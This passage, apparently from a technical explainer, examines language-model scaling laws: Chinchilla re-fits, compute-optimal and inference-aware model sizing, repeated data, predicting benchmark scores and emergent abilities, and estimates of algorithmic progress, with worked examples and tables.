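The re-fit has a higher floor, E, and a data term that falls faster. These two differences cancel within the range of the sweep, but far beyond it the difference in floors matters more. For the largest model in the table, the original fit leaves 0.10 of avoidable loss and the re-fit only 0.06, so a forecaster using the original values would expect much more room for improvement. The re-fit is the better choice, but even its value for B has a standard error of more than 60%.

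### Errors in the parameter counts

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another oddity in the 2022 paper. The parameter counts that paper lists for 50 models do not match the models' listed dimensions. A standard formula applied to the dimensions gives counts that differ from the reported ones by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. A modified formula, which assumes more parameters in the attention layers, matches the reported counts for 44 of the 50 models.

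They re-fitted the scaling law with all three sets of counts and found no significant change in any of its five parameters. They then distorted the counts deliberately to find out what it would take to break the result:

- Multiplying every count by the same factor mostly changed A. The exponents stayed about the same.
- Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters did more harm. With changes of up to 40 million either way (the smallest model has 42 million), α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.
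- Exaggerating the differences between small and large models lowered α, and compressing them raised it.
- Random errors mainly made the estimates less certain.

If β stays near 0.37, the range for α in the second test gives exponents for model size from 0.65 to 0.43. Leaving embedding parameters out of the model's size causes roughly this type of error, because they make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

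Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on the 2022 results. Their tests support this as far as parameter counts go, but they did not vary the training settings or the measured losses. Lourie and colleagues also found that the way parameters are counted matters little, as six definitions of model size all gave a reasonable law. But they judged each law by how well it predicted loss, and a law can predict loss well over a limited range and still lead to a poor choice of model size.

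### What stands now

The re-analyses still support the finding that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, at least for ordinary text. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.53 for computer code, which is also close to a half. The exponent can differ for other kinds of data. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, the best model size grew from 2.5 million to 700 million parameters as compute grew about 3,300-fold, which implies an exponent of about 0.7.

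Long-range predictions of loss have been less reliable. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) applied the standard formula method to four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, then looked for other parameter values that fitted each set at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

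Some of the spread came from poor searching, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. Better searching would not remove all of it. On an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still gave predictions that differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of predictions from all near-best fits, and provide an algorithm that finds it.

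These factors correspond to small differences in loss. Under the re-fitted formula, reducing the loss of the trillion-parameter model above by 0.01 would take about 2.7 times the compute. A forecast can therefore be very accurate about loss and still be badly wrong about the compute needed to reach a target loss.

The formula may also need to change. It treats the effects of model size and data as independent, so extra data lowers loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which the two interact. On 112 high-compute runs held back from the fit, its average error was 0.60%, about a quarter of the standard formula's. The standard formula's error was largest, at 3.47%, on models close to the best balance of size and data. At a loss of 2, that is an error of about 0.07, similar to the gap between the two sets of parameters above. This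 evidence comes from one collection of runs, and the standard formula remains the most widely used.

### Signs of a bad fit

A reader who has only the published results can still check for several warning signs:

- **A narrow range of budgets.** Uncertainty in an exponent grows with distance from the data, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. If the exponent for model size is wrong by 0.05, the predicted size is off by 26% after a 100-fold extrapolation and by 58% after a 10,000-fold one. The trend may also bend. Hoffmann and colleagues got different predictions from the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their data, with hints that very large budgets call for smaller models than their law predicts.
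- **Untuned small runs.** A paper should say how many settings its team tried at each size. The losses can also give a clue: when Porian and colleagues had tuned their models, the best loss at each budget followed a power law with a floor and extrapolated well. It extrapolated poorly in their other experiments.
- **Intervals too tight for the data.** For the formula method, Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, based on a little over 400 runs. The re-fit gives an interval about 50 times wider. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, *Chinchilla Scaling* puts the number needed for such a narrow interval at about 600,000.
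- **Parameters that move when a few points are dropped.** Putting the five excluded runs back into the re-fit raises β from 0.37 to 0.45 and B from about 2,100 to 12,500, with a standard error of almost 62,000 for B.
- **Errors with a pattern.** The differences between measured and predicted losses should look random. If they do not, the formula may be missing something, such as a change in the trend or a problem with the training settings, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). A series of misses in the same direction among the largest runs is especially worrying, because those runs are closest to the one the developer wants to predict.

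## Choosing model size and data for a budget

A developer can use a fitted scaling law to divide a training budget between model size and data. The compute-optimal division gives the lowest loss for that budget. Developers often choose a different division because they also have to pay to serve the model or because they run short of text.

### Deriving the best size

The derivation starts from the loss formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6N), from the rule C = 6ND, leaves the number of parameters N as the only unknown:

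L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term A/N^α falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, and there:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by about α% of its value, while training on 1% fewer tokens raises the data term by about β% of its value. At the best size the two effects cancel. Solving for N gives a closed form, which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues set out in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023):

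N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

With the re-fitted Chinchilla parameters, G is 0.12 and the exponent is 0.513. For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, C/6 is 1.67 × 10²³, so the best model has about 96 billion parameters and trains on 1.7 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. Its predicted loss is 1.960, of which 1.817 is the floor, 0.073 comes from the model's limited size and 0.069 comes from the limited data.

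### How far the answer depends on the fit

The same calculation with the original 2022 parameters gives a very different model.

| Fit | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-fit | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 18 |
| Original, unrounded | 52 billion | 3.2 trillion | 62 |
| Original, as printed | 41 billion | 4.0 trillion | 98 |

Rounding the exponents to two decimal places raises the estimated best ratio from 62 tokens per parameter to 98. The re-fit gives a ratio much closer to the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla was trained with.

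Even after the re-fit, *Chinchilla Scaling* finds that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the data at 10²⁶ FLOP and above. At exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, that range corresponds to a model of 0.6 to 2 trillion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the best ratio stays close to 20 tokens per parameter, falling by only about one with each tenfold increase in compute.

### How flat the optimum is

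These differences in model size matter less than they seem to. Assuming the re-fit is correct, the table shows what happens at 10²⁴ FLOP if a developer picks the wrong size and adjusts the number of training tokens to stay within budget.

| Model size relative to the best | Extra loss | Compute needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Half or twice | 0.004 | 1.2 times |
| A quarter or four times | 0.018 | 1.9 times |
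| A tenth or ten times | 0.05 | about 5.5 times |

A developer who trusted the printed parameters and trained the 41-billion-parameter model would end up with a loss 0.006 higher, which 28% more compute would make up. That is a real cost on an expensive run, but the developer could detect it only by comparing the finished model with one of a different size trained on the same budget.

Larger mistakes visibly affect performance. Gopher was four times the size of Chinchilla and did worse with the same compute. The re-fitted formula predicts that a model of Gopher's size, trained with that compute, would have a loss about 0.02 higher than Chinchilla's. Of that model's avoidable loss, 0.126 comes from limited data and 0.050 from limited size, so the model was too large for the amount of text.

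### What ten times the compute buys

If a developer always chooses the best model size for its compute budget C, avoidable loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the re-fitted parameters, the exponent is −0.178, so ten times the compute multiplies avoidable loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66, a reduction of about a third. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the best model has about 310 billion parameters and trains on 5.3 trillion tokens. Its avoidable loss is 0.095, compared with 0.143 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

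The total loss falls by only 2.4%, from 1.960 to 1.912, because most of the loss is a floor that scaling can't reduce. Halving the part above that floor would take about 49 times the compute.

Dividing the extra compute poorly between model size and data would waste only part of it. If the developer put it all into a larger model and used the same 1.7 trillion tokens, avoidable loss would still fall by 28%. Putting it all into data would reduce avoidable loss by about as much.

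### Training a smaller model for longer

The compute-optimal size minimises loss for a given amount of training compute. It ignores what happens after release, when every token the model reads or writes costs about 2N FLOP. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore fix the loss a developer wants to reach and minimise the total cost of training and serving:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × tokens served

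Suppose a developer wants to match the quality of the 96-billion-parameter model above and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. According to the re-fitted formula, a model with half as many parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on 4.4 trillion tokens.

| | 96 billion parameters | 48 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.7 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 1.00 × 10²⁴ | 1.26 × 10²⁴ |
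| Serving FLOP | 1.92 × 10²⁴ | 0.96 × 10²⁴ |
| Total FLOP | 2.92 × 10²⁴ | 2.22 × 10²⁴ |

The smaller model takes 26% more compute to train but 24% less overall, and half the original size is very close to the size that minimizes total compute at this level of use. The smaller model starts to save compute overall after serving 2.7 trillion tokens. If it served only 1 trillion, it would use 14% more overall, so the developer has to forecast demand before training to choose a size. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once put the company's output at about 100 billion tokens a day, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take 100 days.

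The smaller the model, the more training compute it needs to match the original model's loss. A 24-billion-parameter model would need 31 trillion tokens and 4.5 times the original training compute. Below about 14 billion parameters, the loss due to model size alone exceeds the original model's total avoidable loss, so by this formula no amount of data would be enough. Epoch AI, drawing on earlier work, similarly estimates that overtraining can reduce inference compute at most about 5-fold, in exchange for about 16 times the training compute. The re-fitted formula gives about 14 times for the same saving.

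In one example, Sardana and colleagues calculated that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens would use 17% less total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model instead. They used the published 2022 parameters, which predict a larger benefit from extra data at this scale than the re-fit does.

They also trained 47 models, with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest, and found no point at which more data stopped helping. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of much longer training. The saving in the table above may therefore be somewhat too large. However, serving usually achieves lower utilisation than training, so removing a FLOP from serving tends to save more chip-hours than adding a FLOP to training uses.

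### Recent open models and mixtures of experts

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely train models for release at the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. The main reason is inference cost. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes dense models trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. DeepSeek publishes enough information to calculate this ratio for its mixture-of-experts models, including those in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

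| Model | Training tokens | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 37 billion | 671 billion | 400 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 670 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 284 billion | 2,500 | 110 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 16 billion | 552 billion | 2,800 | 80 |

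The last model uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes and 8 billion for each token it reads. DeepSeek chose this design to cut the cost of running agents, which read far more than they write. Its total parameter count excludes 196 billion parameters in a separate memory module.

Expected use alone probably cannot explain ratios this high. In the worked example, training on about 1,200 tokens per parameter would minimize total compute only if the developer expected to serve roughly 300 trillion tokens. The other reason is that the 20-to-1 rule comes from dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the inactive parameters add capacity without adding much arithmetic, so neither ratio in the table is directly comparable with Chinchilla's.

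*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports scaling experiments on mixture-of-experts models. At every compute budget tested, activating a smaller share of the parameters gave a lower loss, and the advantage over dense models grew with the budget. The team also split the same capacity into more, smaller experts, going from 64 to 512, and an intermediate number worked best.

These laws have to be extrapolated a long way to apply to released models. The runs in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), another study of mixtures of experts, had 11 to 70 tokens per active parameter and used at most 8.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 670 tokens per active parameter and used about 12,000 times as much compute as the largest of those runs. Some published advice also recommends ratios of tokens to parameters outside the range that was tested. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for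 Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) checks 24 published designs. One is a mixture-of-experts law that puts the optimum at 0.12 to 0.68 tokens per parameter, although its training runs had at least 7.57.

### When text runs out

The calculations so far assume that every training token is new. A developer with too little text can go through it several times, and each pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure what repetition is worth. They replaced D in the loss formula with an effective amount of data:

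effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs (R = 3) are equivalent to 3.7 epochs of fresh data, and 16 epochs are equivalent to 10.5. However many times the data is repeated, the total never exceeds the equivalent of 16 epochs of fresh data. In one comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

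By their fit, extra parameters lose value faster than extra epochs, so they advised developers with limited data to put most additional compute into more epochs. However, the formula cannot represent a loss that rises with further training, which happened in some of their runs because of overfitting. An overfitting model increasingly memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting text it has not seen. A developer can recognise this when the loss on training data keeps falling while the loss on held-out data rises.

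*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) added a term for overfitting. In its simplest version, the extra loss is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the amount of repetition, N is the model size and U is the amount of unique data. Repetition therefore does more harm when the model is larger or the dataset is smaller. With enough compute, a developer should train a larger model for fewer epochs, which reverses the earlier advice.

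They tested the advice by training the models chosen using each law. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 law gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, while the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The model chosen using the 2023 law had a loss of 2.96, compared with 2.88 for the other (both converted from perplexity). It was even slightly worse than the model chosen using the same law for half the compute.

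*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated tokens by finding how much fresh data would give the same loss. A second epoch was worth 87 to 102% as much as fresh data. After that, the value fell faster than the 2023 formula predicts. For models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth on average half as much as fresh ones by five or six epochs, while the 2023 formula predicts almost 90%. For models with 300 tokens per parameter, the average fell to half at about ten epochs.

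Suppose a developer with the worked budget of 10²⁴ FLOP has only 435 billion unique tokens and uses them four times. Under the 2023 formula, the repeated tokens are worth about 91% as much as fresh ones, which adds 0.002 to the loss. If they are worth only 70% as much, which is within the range Chai and Xiong measured for four epochs, the loss rises by 0.007, and the developer would need about 30% more compute to make up for it with fresh data.

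The order in which data is repeated also matters. Chai and Xiong found that training repeatedly on one part of the data before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with going through the whole dataset on each pass.

With a fixed dataset, the fitted curves also reach a point where more compute makes the model worse, however the developer divides it between model size and epochs. For 500 million unique tokens, that point was a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. But the experiments all used one training recipe, and other work suggests that the limit depends heavily on the recipe.

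Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With standard settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. The main remedy was weight decay, which discourages memorisation by shrinking the parameters slightly at each update. The largest models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. With weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs tuned for each model size, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

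Training several models separately and averaging their predictions (ensembling) helped further. As the number and size of the models grow without bound, the estimated limit of the loss is 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match. These limits are extrapolated from a few model sizes, but a trained ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much data. An ensemble takes more compute to run because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by training a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, which kept 83% of the improvement.

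Later work turned these findings into rules for a limited budget. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* shows that with fixed training settings, even the law from Lovelace and colleagues implies that loss rises beyond about 10¹⁹ FLOP on 100 million tokens. The paper fits power laws for the best weight decay and learning rate, and chooses the number of models in the ensemble along with model size and epochs. With this method, loss fell from 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP to under 3.20 at 10²⁰, while the earlier recipe never got below 3.35. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), having a model rephrase the existing text lowered the estimated loss limit for ensembles by at least another 0.12.

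Most of these experiments used between 100 million and a few billion unique tokens, thousands of times fewer than DeepSeek's recent models used. The experiments also used mostly dense models, and mixtures of experts may tolerate less repetition. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares mixtures of experts with dense models of up to a billion active parameters and reports that the mixtures overfit more to repeated data.

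## Predicting abilities from compute

Developers can forecast loss well, but users and forecasters care about what a model can do. Researchers usually measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a family of language models built to study scaling. Delphi's developers registered a forecast for the largest model, a run of 10²³ FLOP, and predicted its final loss to within 0.2% using 1/300 of the run's compute. The same model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard curve to the GSM8K scores of smaller Delphi models. Even when the fit included models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute, its prediction was still 12 points too low.

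### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first predicted a "task loss", which measures how improbable a model finds the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. For this they used the standard loss formula, with new constants for each benchmark. They then converted task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

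accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

L is the task loss, b is the score from guessing, and a is the difference between b and the highest possible score. L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k sets the curve's steepness (k is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls). The table shows an invented benchmark with four answer choices per question, where b = 25%, a = 75%, L₀ = 1 and k = −8.

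| Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 26% |
| 1.3 | 31% |
| 1.1 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 77% |
| 0.7 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 99% |

The loss falls by 0.2 from each row to the next, but accuracy rises by 5 points at either end of the curve and by 28 in the middle. A forecaster therefore needs to know where on the curve a model is.

Bhagia and colleagues fitted both steps to 16 models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training these took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two models they wanted to predict, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four of eight benchmarks, the predictions for both models were within 2 points of the true accuracy, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points. The method did worst on a set of hard science questions, where its predictions were about 17% below the true scores. Errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where a small model's results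 fluctuated a lot towards the end of training, so a developer can spot many of the unreliable predictions in advance.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that two steps compound each other's errors and that a single formula does better:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If ten times the compute halves the left-hand side, for example, successive tenfold increases raise accuracy from 6% to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. The average error was 2.0 points on twelve benchmarks, though it was 5.6 on GSM8K. Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a single step with a different formula, and were off by more than 30 points on average. The two results are hard to compare because Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated at most 6.7-fold beyond the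 compute in their fit, while Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated roughly 80-fold and 200-fold. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing.

Such low scores cause the worst failures. If every small model scores near zero, almost any S-curve fits them. The standard curve, fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models, predicted that a 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave the models help, such as part of a worked solution, so that even weak ones solved some problems. They fitted one curve to both compute and the amount of help, then used it to predict scores without help. Across five families of models, this cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. On Delphi, models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP were enough to predict the GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP model to within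 3 points. The method needs a benchmark with worked solutions, and on Delphi it also needed several runs at each compute budget. With only one run at each, the average error tripled to 10.2 points.

### Why scores seem to jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called abilities emergent if they are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

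Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from the way researchers score answers (summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The scores would stay near zero and then jump, although the model improved at an even pace. Many of the jumps disappear when researchers use a continuous measure, such as the probability of each correct token.

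Some jumps remain after this change of measure, according to work by Du and others cited in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on chance in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. The models differed only in size and in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models generalising well and others failing. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden jump from failure to success.

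The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. They found the same pattern in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after resetting its last layers and training it further with 80 seeds. On a multiple-choice exam, one cluster scored near zero because the models did not answer in the required format, while the other scored at least as well as guessing. A model three times as large succeeded with every seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces similar jumps during training to the moment a model learns which earlier tokens matter for a task.

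Some jumps in ability are due to the choice of measure and others to chance. The evidence for chance comes from small or partly reset models, because hundreds of large training runs would be too expensive. Larger models seem to fail less often. On a benchmark that averages many skills, jumps in single skills should partly cancel out. A forecast about one ability, such as a dangerous one, is safer stated as the probability that a model of a given size will have it.

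### How often benchmark laws fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to use or jumped upwards. The 39% figure is a little too pessimistic for the methods above, because the paper tested whether accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task with a clean S-curve could therefore count as a failure.

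Their other results are more worrying for forecasters. Two groups had trained models on some of the same data and tested them on the same set of common-sense questions. One group's scores followed a clean trend and the other's went up and down, apparently because of details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that when they measured loss on program code instead of web pages, the training dataset that had looked better for one task looked worse.

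Loss predicts ability much more reliably within a single dataset. In their later work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or training settings. Forecasters therefore can't rely on a loss-to-score curve from one developer's models to predict the scores of another's. S-curves may also be too rigid for some tasks. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), S-curves had an average error of 3.56% on 66 tasks, compared with 1.99% for a neural network trained on the records of many other models.

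### Comparing released models

Outsiders seldom have the compute to train their own set of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, showed that they can use released models instead. They collected the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes from the same developer and training recipe. A single number for each model, roughly a weighted average of its scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three numbers accounted for about 97%. In simplified form, with one number for capability, their law is:

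capability = θ × log(training compute) + ν

log-odds of success on a task = β × capability + α

Taking the log-odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns an S-curve into a straight line. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. β and α are the same for all families, so every released model helps to fit the second equation, even if its compute is secret. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions.

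Only the first equation matters for forecasts from compute, and the families have to be kept separate in it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used measure of general ability. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends, again through an S-curve, on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks put all the models on one scale, even those with no benchmark in common. Epoch AI has since expanded the index to 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

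Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from additional compute within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models per generation. On their original scale, ten times the compute added 0.39 units on average, ranging from 0.28 to 0.46 across generations. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so ten times the compute added about as much as eight months of progress at the frontier.

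Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a much larger sample of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed the log-odds of each model's MMLU-Pro score on the logarithm of its training compute, with separate terms for release period and developer. MMLU-Pro is a set of exam questions in many subjects. Across all 809 models, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.789 (standard error 0.192), which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 (95% interval about 1.5 to 3.2). A model that scored 50% would reach 69% with ten times the compute, or 60% to 76% across the interval.

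| Sample | Models | Coefficient (standard error) | 50% rises to | Implied algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 69% | 7.5 times |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 71% | 2.2 times |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 75% | 1.7 times |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 61% | 51 times |

The last column shows how much less compute a model needed for the same score by the end of the period because of methods that spread across the industry. Mertens and colleagues report the 7.5, and the other figures come from applying their formula to their other samples. This gain is 10 raised to a power, which is the period effect divided by the compute coefficient, so a small coefficient produces a very large gain. In the second and third rows, the period effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

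A forecaster interested in the most capable models should put more weight on the last row, where the return to compute is less than half that for smaller models. Compute efficiency also varies widely between individual models. Even after allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging over poorly trained models by fitting its S-curve near the top of the range of scores at each level of compute.

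### What the compute coefficient absorbs

Newer models usually have better algorithms and data as well as more compute. A regression that includes only compute attributes the gains from all three to compute. The figures from Ho and colleagues show how large the error could be. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If a forecaster attributed the whole annual gain of 0.55 units to that growth, ten times the compute would seem to add 0.90 units, compared with 0.39 within a model family. For a developer that scaled up an existing recipe, the forecast would overstate the gain by more than a factor of two.

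Comparing models within a family removes most of this problem but leaves few data points. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a given capability by 6 each year, but their range runs from 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the compute slope, which was much lower for LLaMA 3.1 than for the two earlier generations, for reasons they could not explain.

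Mertens and colleagues instead use the terms for period and developer to separate the effects. These terms capture only the average for each period and each developer, so if a company improves its methods while its budget grows, the compute coefficient can still include some of that improvement.

Errors in the compute figures bias the results in the opposite direction. For closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's estimates, and random errors in compute make its effect look smaller than it is. This may be one reason for the low coefficient among large models. Removing the website's estimates left their main conclusions unchanged, but single comparisons can depend heavily on them. For example, Mertens and colleagues assume that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. They attribute 2.9 points of log-odds to scaling, more than the entire 2.5-point rise between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5,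 and conclude that GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient. However, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after GPT-5 came out, reports that no company had clearly completed even a 10²⁷ FLOP run. With a tenth of the assumed compute and the same coefficients, scaling would explain about 2.1 points of the rise.

Benchmarks also become less useful once most models score close to the maximum, because the remaining differences in score are a poor measure of ability. Flawed questions can put the highest achievable score well below 100%. Epoch AI found errors in about 40% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and rescales those scores accordingly. Combining many benchmarks helps at the top of the scale, but the newest and hardest ones have few good scores to calibrate them, so Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty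 of those benchmarks.

### Compute and algorithms together

All these methods treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier that is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed important innovations from a small modern model, one at a time and together, and could account for less than 10-fold of the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency previously estimated for 2012 to 2023. Other research suggests that innovations they did not test might add up to another 10-fold.

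Most of the remaining gain seems to come from improvements that help more at larger scales. The biggest was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind current language models. In the experiments, a transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. This move and the change from the 2020 to the 2022 advice on model size and data together make up 88% of the efficiency gain that could be reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. The models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. The experiments are stronger evidence that the gain depends on scale than of its exact size.

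If better algorithms are worth much less without a larger compute budget, some of the gain that a regression attributes to algorithmic progress is a return to compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to use them. The slope within a model family may then understate how much a growing budget improves abilities over several years, because developers can also switch to methods that suit larger runs. The slope is still the better guide to the effect of scaling up a fixed training recipe.

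### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was clearly better, scoring 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale when set to reason at length, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

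The training methods behind reasoning models such as o1 made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the newer post-training to match a model that used $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training.

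The case shows that forecasters cannot rank models by training compute when their recipes differ. If scores rose with compute at the same rate as within the LLaMA families, matching GPT-5 by scaling up GPT-4.5 alone would have taken about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute, or 16 to 106 times depending on the family. Much of GPT-5's score also depends on long reasoning during use, which is not counted in training compute.

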